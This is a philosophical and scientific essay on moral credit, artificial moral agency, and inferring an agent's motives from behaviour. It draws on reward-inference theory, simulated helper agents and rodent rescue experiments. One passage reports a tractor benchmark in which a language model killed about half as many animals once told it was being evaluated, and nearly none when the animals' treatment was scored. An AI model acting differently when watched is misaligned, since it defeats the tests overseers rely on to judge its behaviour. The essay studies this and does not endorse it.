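Arpaly and Markovits disagree about how much it matters what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Markovits describes a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the time. She thinks he deserves full credit for the rescue, because he did it for the right reasons and his dog was in fact safe. Arpaly gives more credit to people with deeper moral concern, and what they would do under harder conditions can show how deep it is. In her view, someone who would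 keep helping strangers even while severely depressed deserves more praise than someone who helps only when life is going well.

Other philosophers think that matching reasons are not enough. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016) that the agent must want to do what is right and know that the act is right. Huck doesn't know this, so he gets no credit of this kind, though readers may still like him. Sliwa's view is attractive because it rules out lucky successes. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, had earlier described a sympathetic person who sees somebody struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy would lead this person to help a thief as readily as anyone else. If kindness produces right acts only when circumstances are favourable, it looks no more reliable than the shopkeeper's prudence.

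Arpaly and Markovits can answer that Huck responded to the fact that Jim was a person, as well as to his distress, and that responding to this fact doesn't lead to helping museum thieves. This seems the better account of Huck, but Sliwa's view handles another kind of case better. Suppose a woman has to divide her late father's belongings and wants to do it fairly. She can't see what would be fair, so she asks a wise friend and follows the advice without grasping the reasons for it. She knows what is right because her friend told her, and she does it because it is right. It would be harsh to deny her all credit, but she wasn't moved by the facts that make the division fair.

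A still stricter view would require the agent to understand why the act is right. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, sets out the abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills thinks such understanding involves, including following someone else's explanation, explaining the matter in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. Huck could not explain why he was right to protect Jim, because he thought he was wrong.

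All these views agree that a boy who tells the armed men the same lie because he wants to sell Jim further down the river deserves no credit for sending them away. An observer in the men's boat would hear the same words from both boys and could not tell from them which boy deserved praise.

### How people judge mixed motives

Psychologists have found that people can judge someone who helps others out of self-interest more harshly than someone who acts out of self-interest and helps no one. George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014) report four experiments on this in *Tainted Altruism*. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Those who read about the shelter rated him as less moral, although his motive was the same and his work there benefited people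 in need.

Newman and Cain's explanation is that when participants read about the shelter, they compared him with someone who volunteers there without an ulterior motive, and he fell short. When they read about the coffee shop, it didn't occur to them that he could have been helping the homeless.

Another experiment concerned the clothing company Gap, which gave 50 per cent of the profits from certain products to the fight against AIDS. Participants thought less of the company when the researchers reminded them that it kept the other half, but better of it when asked to consider that it did not have to give anything.

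These results are evidence about how people judge, but they don't show that the shelter volunteer was the worse man. If he deserves no credit for his help, that only makes him level with the man in the coffee shop. The Gap experiment also suggests that these judgements are unstable, because the company's conduct was the same whichever comparison participants had in mind.

### Moral agents without minds

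People also ask whether an agent is a moral agent at all, perhaps before deciding whether it deserves credit or blame. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without requiring a mind. They count an action as moral or immoral if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent that can perform such actions as a moral agent.

An earthquake can also cause great harm, so they need a definition of "agent" that excludes it. They propose three criteria:

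- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its own state without a stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** the agent's experience can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what the observer looks at. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a "level of abstraction". They illustrate it with Menace, a machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it used, which makes those moves less likely. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games,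 Menace never loses.

Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level of abstraction it isn't adaptive. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, and at that level it meets all three criteria for agency. If the observer can also see into the boxes, what looked like a change in its rules is one fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

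To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi and Sanders imagine a hospital security camera that shows two agents, H and W, who monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial. They argue that an observer who can't tell which is which should count both as moral agents.

They define a good agent by a threshold. Suppose an email filter handles 1,000 messages and its users will tolerate errors in up to 2 per cent of them. The filter counts as morally good if it misplaces 12 messages (1.2 per cent) and morally evil if it misplaces 30 (3 per cent). For a hospital thermostat, the measure could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. People choose the tolerance by making ethical judgements, so the moral content of the verdict comes from them, not from the filter.

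Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil it causes, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They compare artificial agents with search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although the search is a game to them. Oedipus, in the Greek myth, is accountable but not responsible for killing his father, since he tried hard to avoid it. Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, and they recommend correcting, disconnecting or deleting a harmful one.

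### Objections to mindless moral agency

Under the proposal, Menace stops being an agent when somebody looks inside its matchboxes, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Floridi and Sanders accept this because they think every description of a system depends on a level of abstraction, and some levels suit a purpose better than others. But if the purpose is to find out who should answer for a harm, ignorance of how the machine works is a poor reason to count it as an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops this point by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. A fixed table of instructions may control a program that looks autonomous to its users. At the designer's level, where the table is visible, the program isn't a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

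Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), objects that moral agents must be capable of action in a stricter sense. She lists five conditions from standard theories of action: the agent has an internal state of beliefs, desires and an intention to act; it does something outwardly; the internal state causes the outward behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on somebody whom it can help or harm. She thinks that computers can meet every condition except the first. In her view they have no mental states, and even if they had, they would lack "intendings to act", which come from an agent's freedom. For example, John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible, but John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention to act.

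Johnson concludes that computers are "moral entities" and parts of human moral action. In her view they aren't morally neutral, but they are never moral agents on their own. She gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a war. It explodes without anyone's help, but its designer made it explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it, so their intentions help explain the death. She says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways to infect them, because it learns as its designer programmed it to.

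She is right that a full account of the harm must include the designer and the user. Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is weaker. She calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious" and says that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it in the morally relevant way. That would justify doubt about whether computers can be free, but she denies that they can be.

Other critics argue that moral agents must be conscious. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), first distinguishes action from mere change. A tree grows leaves but does not act. Dogs and people both act, but only people can deliberate about reasons. Himma argues that the standard conditions for moral agency all presuppose consciousness, so artificial moral agents are possible only if machines can be conscious.

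Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a human moral agent does, giving to charity and defending the weak, but feels nothing. Suppose it is standing on a woman's foot and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain and so doesn't understand it. She thinks agents who can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

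Véliz also rejects the separation of accountability from responsibility. In her view, to identify someone as a moral agent is already to treat them as a proper target of praise and blame. A tornado also operates without human help, and nobody considers it an agent for that reason. Some of her other remarks fit narrower programs better than today's language models. She writes, for example, that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but a language model will often change its answer when a user offers an argument. Her main argument would still apply to such a model, because it depends on whether the system feels anything.

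Semler answers that information about pain can serve most of the functions that Véliz assigns to feeling it. People know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what an octopus feels. A man can understand why disloyalty matters before any friend has betrayed him. Similarly, an agent without consciousness could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, treat this as a reason to act, and act differently if the pain were absent. Véliz's best reply is that the people in these examples have all felt something, which gives them a starting point for understanding what they haven't felt. Semler concedes that no existing agent has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such an agent is possible is partly speculative.

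Even if Semler is right, her argument doesn't support Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. Her unconscious agent must still act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. The email filter does none of these things, however accurately it sorts messages. Semler calls accounts like Floridi and Sanders's highly revisionary because they change the criteria for moral agency. She and Véliz disagree about what has to happen inside a moral agent, but neither thinks that good effects are enough to make something one.

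### Asking how to treat the system

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think this debate has become unproductive. They find that participants often mean different things by "moral agency", so it is unclear whether they disagree, and that the debate does little to help people who must decide what to do with actual machines. They propose asking how far artificial systems should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

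When a hospital's dosing program gives a patient a fatal dose, staff can disconnect the program and engineers can correct it without settling whether it has a mind. An inquiry can ask who approved it. Véliz's most practical argument is that if people blame the program, those who designed and approved it may escape the blame they deserve, and others will have less reason to be careful.

How we should treat a system can still depend on what it is like inside. A practice that aims to make wrongdoers feel remorse is pointless if the wrongdoer can't feel any. Véliz says that locking up a robot that doesn't value its freedom would be mere theatre. Which facts matter therefore depends on the practice, and some practices require only that the system caused the harm.

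Fossa (2020), in *Etica funzionale*, suggests a modest way to talk about systems that take over morally sensitive tasks. Somebody choosing videos for a friend's children would use moral judgement to leave out offensive ones. If a recommendation program does the choosing, its designers need to give it something that produces similar results, which Fossa calls a functional analogue of moral judgement. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude from the similar results that the program and the person are moral agents of the same kind.

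Matthew Brophy takes a similar position on language models in *Black Box Deployed*, where he assumes that they are not moral agents. He offers ten criteria for judging whether a model is ready to make morally weighty decisions, and illustrates them with imaginary dilemmas for a self-driving public bus. Among these criteria, "moral concordance" means that the system's behaviour consistently agrees with widely accepted moral principles, social norms and desired ethical outcomes. "Context sensitivity" means that it identifies what matters in a particular situation and adjusts. "Normative integrity" is consistent fidelity to a set of values, despite biases in the training data. "Corrigibility" requires the system to change properly when people correct it, and "resilience" requires it to withstand attempts to make it misbehave.

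The other five criteria are metaethical awareness, trustworthiness, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Functional autonomy is the ability to work independently within ethical limits, and moral imagination includes contributing moral ideas that go beyond the training data. Partial transparency requires the system to offer reasons that people can understand and assess. Brophy accepts that these reasons may not describe the process that produced the decision, and calls the standard "sound confabulation".

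He describes a system as having a kind of moral competence if it does well on such criteria. "Moral performance" is a clearer term for this, meaning that the system produces morally appropriate outputs. "Moral competence" can then be kept for producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A bus that brakes for a pedestrian and gives an acceptable reason afterwards has performed well, but whether it is competent depends on whether it braked because of such considerations.

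Moral concordance also can't guarantee that an act is right, because widely accepted norms can be wrong. A system that agreed with the norms of Huck's society would have told the armed men where to find Jim. Brophy's other criteria might help, since a system with enough moral imagination could question those norms, but people who accepted the norms might then "correct" it.

The following table shows how far a functional classification settles each verdict, and what an observer would need to know besides.

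| Verdict | Does the classification settle it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| The act meets the criterion | Yes | Nothing |
| The act is right | Sometimes, if effects determine rightness and the criterion covers all the relevant ones | For lying promises and some discrimination, the agent's intentions or reasons |
| The agent deserves moral credit | No | The reasons that moved the agent and, for Sliwa, knowledge that the act is right |
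| The agent is a source of good or harm | Yes, if the record shows what caused the effects | Nothing about guidance |
| The agent is a moral agent | Yes for Floridi and Sanders, once it meets their three criteria | For Johnson, intentions that come from freedom; for Himma and Véliz, consciousness or feeling; for Semler, responsiveness to moral reasons and understanding |
| The agent is responsible for the act | No | Intentional states at least, and on stricter views the capacities of a moral agent |
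| The system is fit for use | Largely, on the view in *Black Box Deployed* | Whether its good behaviour will continue in new situations, which may depend on what guides it |
| The agent has moral values | No | Whether it has values that can guide its actions |

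## How to infer what guides an action from behaviour

An observer who wants to know whether an agent has moral values often has little evidence except the agent's past behaviour. Even a long record of good behaviour favours one explanation over another only if the record would be less likely under the other. An observer cannot tell honesty from prudence by reading the two shopkeepers' ledgers, however many years they cover, because a prudent shopkeeper would be as likely as an honest one to charge regular customers fair prices.

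Machine learning researchers study a precise version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. They start with an agent's behaviour and try to work out which reward it was pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. "Reward" here means whatever the agent is trying to get, which may differ from the score its designers used in training.

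### Different rewards with the same best policy

In the standard model, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step the agent waits for it, so later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy gives the highest total discounted reward on average.

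Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how designers can add bonuses to a reward without changing which policy is best, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, which share its title, give an example of a careless bonus. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. The bicycle can now score more by riding in circles and collecting the bonus repeatedly. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when their learning program drove a bicycle round its starting point in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

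The solution is to give every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to add only the discounted change in potential:

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The bicycle then loses points for moving back, so it can't gain by circling. Ng and colleagues proved that *R* and *R′* always have the same optimal policies. The added term lowers the long-run value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so it can't change which action is best.

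The theorem also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose a robot beside a trapped companion can either free it or wait. The robot gets 5 points for freeing its companion and nothing for waiting, and *γ* is 0.9. If the trapped state has a potential of 5 and the free state has a potential of 0, the new reward is 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 0 for freeing the companion and 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for waiting.

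The original reward gives the robot points for a rescue, while the new one gives it none but penalises it for every step its companion stays trapped. We might call the first motive joy in helping and the second relief from distress. Under either reward, the robot frees its companion at once and would lose exactly half a point by waiting one step longer.

A change in the situation can distinguish the two robots. Suppose somebody opens a door, and freeing the companion takes slightly more effort than walking out. If the relief-seeking robot suffers only while it is in the room, it will leave, whereas the robot that enjoys rescues will stay. The theorem still holds, because another reward would match the rescuer's behaviour in the new situation too, though it would have to include a 5-point penalty for leaving. The open door therefore rules out one account of the robot's motives, but not every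 rival account.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains when the observer has unlimited data. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves even more open than the choice of potential, and reveals very little about rewards in states the agent never visits. An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative. If it errs less often when more is at stake, the frequency of its errors indicates how much it cares. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even for such agents, richer data from one environment can't remove the ambiguity about potentials.

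Varied environments help more. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the environments an observer has seen, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if the observer can't identify it completely. Skalse and colleagues also note that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate reward leads to the same result. Someone who only wants a robot that frees its companion needn't care whether it acts from joy or relief, though someone deciding whether to praise it might.

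### A goal and a way of pursuing it

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption, because people forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. They represent all of this by a "planner" *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward together explain a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Their first theorem states that

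for every policy *π* and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns *π*. So any behaviour is compatible with any goal if the agent can be bad enough at pursuing it.

The man who helped with the pushchair at the station may have wanted the woman to reach the top of the steps and known how to bring that about. He may have wanted nothing and acted like a machine that always lifts pushchairs. Or he may have wanted her to fail, but always do the opposite of what would achieve his goals. To express this last possibility, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed planner with the reversed goal fits his behaviour exactly as well as the original pair.

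Most people would reject the malicious bungler as a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't justify rejecting it. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the malicious bungler needs very little extra code, just enough to reverse two signs. The explanation that the man has no goals is among the simplest. A realistic explanation would have to include all his biases, which probably makes it longer, though the arguments for this are informal. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

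More observations don't rule out the malicious bungler either, because he would behave exactly like the kind man in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions, so they usually agree about one another's motives.

We have some independent reason to assume that evolved agents are somewhat competent, since an animal that reliably did the opposite of what would get it food would soon starve. We can therefore watch how an animal pursues food when it is hungry, and assume that it pursues its other goals in a similar way. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a similar approach for learned models of behaviour, using examples from tasks where the reward is known to interpret behaviour where it isn't. This assumes that agents plan in the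 same way in both kinds of task, which could be wrong.

An agent's beliefs are another unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical program that has exact data on the outcomes of two treatments in ordinary patients. Doctors want to use it for patients on another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of causal beliefs fit the program's data. Under one, treatment A would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B in 80 per cent; under the other, A would succeed in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. Even if we know that the program aims for the best outcome, we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

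Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out particular choices by an agent in a new situation. But they prove that the observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent believes its action is harmful or fair. This matters for moral credit, because an agent that gives somebody poison, believing it is medicine, may have excellent motives.

### One helper and four motives

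An observer therefore can't be completely certain about motives, but can still show that some explanations are much more likely than others. Suppose Ruth carries an elderly neighbour's shopping up to his flat every Saturday, though he never thanks her. She may be concerned about him, enjoy the tea they have together afterwards, like the compliments she gets from the residents who sit in the entrance hall, or do it out of habit.

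An observer could wait for three unusual Saturdays. On one, the neighbour is out until the evening and has left Ruth a key, so there will be no tea. On another, the entrance hall is empty. On the third, the lift is broken and Ruth would have to climb six flights. The table gives illustrative probabilities that she brings the shopping, depending on what motivates her.

| Motive | Ordinary Saturday | No contact afterwards | No observer | Higher cost |
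|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wish for company | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wish for praise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Habit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Bayes' rule says how much each observation should change the observer's mind. For two hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and some evidence *E*,

*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*H*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂)]

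The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If Ruth helps on an ordinary Saturday, the odds of concern against company change by a factor of 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. If she helps when there will be no tea, the factor is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. About 28 ordinary Saturdays would have the same effect, but that figure depends on the small difference between 0.95 and 0.9, which are both guesses. If ordinary help were equally likely under both motives, no number of ordinary Saturdays would change the odds.

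A failure to help can be even more informative. Suppose Ruth stays at home when there is no tea. The probability of this is 0.1 if concern guides her and 0.8 if company does, so the odds of concern fall to an eighth of what they were.

A single test isn't enough, because it can only separate motives that would lead to different behaviour in that test. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the four motives a probability of 25 per cent. After Ruth has helped once without the prospect of tea and once with nobody in the hall, company and praise fall to about 9 per cent each. The two tests don't distinguish concern from habit, which both rise to about 41 per cent.

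To tell concern from habit, the observer needs a Saturday when Ruth knows her neighbour has enough food, perhaps because his daughter has just filled the fridge and told her so. Suppose the probability that Ruth still brings food is 0.1 if she acts from concern, since he doesn't need it, and 0.8 if she acts from habit. If she doesn't bring any, concern becomes 4.5 times as likely as habit. Psychologists call this kind of test devaluation. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers use it on animals, whose purposive actions stop when the result loses its value but whose habits continue.

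The calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities, which come from the observer's assumptions about how people with each motive behave. This is where it relies on Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Ruth may have several motives at once, in which case she might usually help without the tea, but less often than with it. The table also omits motives that nobody thought of. If Ruth helps to avoid feeling guilty, she may behave in all of these tests just as she would if she helped out of concern. The God-fearing shopkeeper raises the same difficulty, because his fear of punishment made him fair in every sale. Experimenters who study helping in rodents and people have had to devise further conditions to deal with such motives.

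### Measuring motivation by cost

The broken lift is the least informative of the three tests in the table. If Ruth climbs the stairs, the odds that her motive is concern rather than company rise by a factor of only 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Extra effort makes help less likely whatever the motive is, so this test mainly measures how strong the motive is.

Animal researchers use effort in this way. In a progressive-ratio experiment, an animal has to repeat an action more and more often to get the same reward, for example 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times. Researchers treat the point where it gives up, called the break point, as an index of motivation. Another method uses a T-shaped maze with a small reward in one arm and a large one in the other. Once the animal knows where both are, the researchers put a barrier in front of the large reward and record how often the animal climbs over it. They can also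 raise the barrier or shrink the large reward step by step until the animal switches to the small one, to find the point where it values both options equally.

Mao and colleagues wanted to turn such measurements into a test of moral motivation that would work on people and machines alike. Their example is a man who volunteers for a charity. If he does it to impress somebody, he should stop when that person moves to another site, and longer shifts should put him off sooner than they would put off somebody who wants to help. But a volunteer who carries on may simply be the kind of person who never reacts to costs. Mao and colleagues therefore propose two criteria for saying that one individual behaves more morally than another:

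- The individual's morally relevant behaviour is less sensitive to cost.
- The individual's morally neutral behaviour still adapts to cost.

If Ruth climbs six flights with the neighbour's shopping, she does well on the first criterion. If she also climbs six flights every day to fetch a free newspaper she never reads, she fails the second, and we learn less about her from her help.

### The tall and short fruit-pickers

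Mao and colleagues tried the method on pairs of reinforcement-learning agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. A short agent can digest only the yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, doesn't know which plants are trees, and fails in 70 per cent of its attempts to pick from shrubs. They counted an event as help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To help, the tall agent therefore had to learn what the short agent's failed attempts meant.

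The short agent's reward depended only on what it ate. The tall agent also lost points for being better off than its partner:

*r′*ₜₐₗₗ = *r*ₜₐₗₗ − *β* max(*r̃*ₜₐₗₗ − *r̃*ₛₕₒᵣₜ, 0)

Here *r*ₜₐₗₗ is the tall agent's reward from eating at that moment. The terms with a tilde are each agent's running total of rewards, in which older rewards fade by 2.5 per cent per step. The weight *β* sets how much inequality reduces the tall agent's reward. If its running total is 10 and its partner's is 6, the gap is 4, so it loses 3 points when *β* is 0.75, 2 points when *β* is 0.5 and 1 point when *β* is 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent with each of these weights.

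To vary how much the tall agent sacrificed by helping, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent could live well on the red side but had nothing to eat while crossing. The desert was up to 15 units wide during training and from 0 to 20 in the test, which included widths that were new to the agents. During the test, the training algorithm no longer changed the agents' networks, but the agents had a memory that let them adapt to their situation.

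The agent with the weight of 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping meant giving up more. This is a useful check of the method, because Mao and colleagues had set the strength of the motive themselves, and ranking the three agents by how much they helped gave the right order. An observer can't check an inference about Ruth this way, because the observer doesn't know the strength of her motive beforehand.

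But they tested only the first criterion and didn't measure how the agents responded to costs when nobody needed help. They acknowledge that they therefore can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. The agent with the highest weight may simply have been inflexible. They also doubt that the agents would understand the difference if the short agent were absent, which suggests that the agents might keep picking fruit for nobody.

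The reward term is also an odd substitute for concern. It penalises the tall agent for being ahead, so there would be no penalty if both agents went hungry. The tall agent could also close the gap by eating less, which wouldn't feed its partner. Mao and colleagues call such terms intrinsic motivations. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning this phrase normally covers any interpretable term that somebody adds to a reward function. It doesn't imply that the agent values another's good for its own sake.

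### Persistence and strong preferences

Even if an agent met both criteria, it would be unclear whether it had a moral motive or only a strong preference that leads it to help. Suppose Ruth craves the admiration of the residents in the hall. She climbs six flights to earn it, but drives to a cheaper supermarket to save a pound on her own groceries. She meets both criteria because she persists in the morally relevant behaviour and responds sensibly to costs elsewhere. Someone only mildly concerned about the neighbour would meet them less well.

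Giving up doesn't show that a moral motive was missing either. Mao and colleagues accept that even a sincere volunteer will change his behaviour if the shifts become long enough. Sometimes he ought to, for example if his own children need him at home. Markovits's dog-lover is a similar case.

The method works better if we vary what the help achieves as well as how much effort it takes. A woman who wants admiration should be less willing to climb the stairs when nobody is there to see her, whereas one who is concerned about her neighbour should be less willing when his fridge is already full. Once such tests have identified a woman's motive, how far she will climb measures how strong it is.

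*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes experiments in which one simulated agent, the Possessor, can pass food to another, the Partner. The experiments vary the link between the two agents' needs. When the Possessor could see the Partner's energy level but its own state didn't depend on it, it rarely passed food. When a hungry Partner made the Possessor's own state worse, the Possessor learned to share, and both survived much longer. Among Possessors affected in this way, those that could also see the Partner's energy level passed food more often when it was low than those that couldn't.

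The experiments in a later version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), show that knowing about another's need is not enough to make these agents help. The paper concludes that prosocial behaviour requires at least an internalised motivation for the well-being of others, which is too general, since the evolved robots shared food without any such motivation. The Possessor also restores its own balance when it feeds its Partner, so a wish for relief would explain its behaviour as well as concern would. To distinguish the two, the experimenters could offer it a way to break the link without feeding the Partner, like the open door in the earlier example, and see which it chose.

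### A cost test with control objects

*HarvestBench*, the tractor simulation, comes closer to providing the control that Mao and colleagues lacked. Besides animals, the language models encounter hay bales, which they can flatten without penalty, and rocks, which dent the tractor and use up 10 units of fuel if hit. All nine models avoided almost every rock, so they could take the penalties into account.

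Under the briefing that mentions morality, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4 per cent of the animals it met but 70 per cent of the bales, so its restraint was largely specific to animals. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over 0.9 per cent of the animals and only 1 per cent of the bales. It wrote in its messages that it didn't want to damage the bales. The two models would have looked equally merciful in a test with only animals, but Sol's record fits a general caution about hitting things.

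The researchers also increased the fuel needed for a detour. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it took 8. Terra became only slightly less careful as detours took more fuel, and still spared about 95 per cent of the animals at the highest level. Terra did very well by this measure, but its persistence depended on the briefing, since under the neutral briefing it drove over every animal it met.

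All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and all of them killed boars more often than pigs. Pigs and boars can presumably suffer about equally, so this pattern would be surprising if concern about suffering were the only motive. *HarvestBench* suggests that the models spare farm animals partly because the animals are worth something to the farmer. Alternatively, the models may treat some of the wild animals as pests.

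The experiment also included something like the observer in Ruth's entrance hall. When the researchers told the models that they were being evaluated, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19 to about 10 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. When the researchers said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both rates fell below 1 per cent. So Sonnet 5 could have spared far more animals than it did at first, and the prospect of a score affected its choices more than the animals alone had.

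Language models may help only because a prompt tells them to, a motive that Ruth's table doesn't include. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed models in a simulated hunter-gatherer society and assigned each a moral type, from selfish to universally caring. They were studying which types survive, and they state that the agents are following instructions. A universally caring agent in this society might give away food it badly needs, but a test of whether it makes such sacrifices would only show how thoroughly it follows its prompt.

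When behaviour doesn't settle what caused it, researchers can also look inside the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a model divides a sum between itself and another player. Without special instructions, it gave away 46.4 per cent on average. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under prompts that were identical except that they cast it as generous or selfish, looked for features associated with the difference, and tested whether these features influenced its choices. Such a test can show that an internal feature is a cause of giving, which records of its giving alone cannot. But a feature found by telling a model to play a generous person might represent either generosity or the role it was told to play. To distinguish these, the researchers would need to know whether the same feature influences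 giving when the model hasn't been told to give, and whether the feature responds to what the other player needs.

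## Experiments on what moves animals and people to help

The observer who visited Ruth on three unusual Saturdays changed one thing at a time and watched whether she still helped. Psychologists and biologists have done much the same with rats, mice and people, and have argued for years about which motives their changes rule out. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) report in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* that most researchers define prosocial behaviour purely by its costs and benefits, but some count it as prosocial only if concern for the other animal drives it. A rat that frees its companion could therefore be prosocial under the first definition but not the second.

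### Rats that free trapped cagemates

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a clear plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing the door hard enough to tip it over. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door after a set time, an experimenter opened it halfway so that either rat could open it the rest of the way, but this didn't count as a rescue.

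Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door regularly, usually after about a week. In the control conditions, the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while a cagemate sat behind a perforated screen. Only 5 of the 40 rats in these conditions learned to open the door regularly.

So the rats weren't opening the door just because they enjoyed it. They also weren't opening it by accident while rushing about near an agitated companion. Once they had learned how, they opened it soon after entering the arena and nearly always pushed it up with their heads. At first they froze when the door fell over, but later they didn't, as if they expected it.

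Several motives could still explain this. In *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2023) name three main candidates: empathy, relief of the helper's own distress, and a desire for social contact. Ben-Ami Bartal and her co-authors tested the desire for social contact by changing the arena so that the trapped rat could only escape into a separate compartment. Nine rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate for about a month, although the two rats could not meet afterwards. The same rats eventually stopped opening the door when the tube was empty.

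In another test, nine rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. By the second week they opened both equally quickly. They ate 3.5 chips on average, and the freed cagemate ate the rest. Control rats, which had an empty tube in place of the cagemate's, ate 4.8. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this sharing, which accurately describes who ate what, but a rat might also leave some chocolate because it is busy with its companion.

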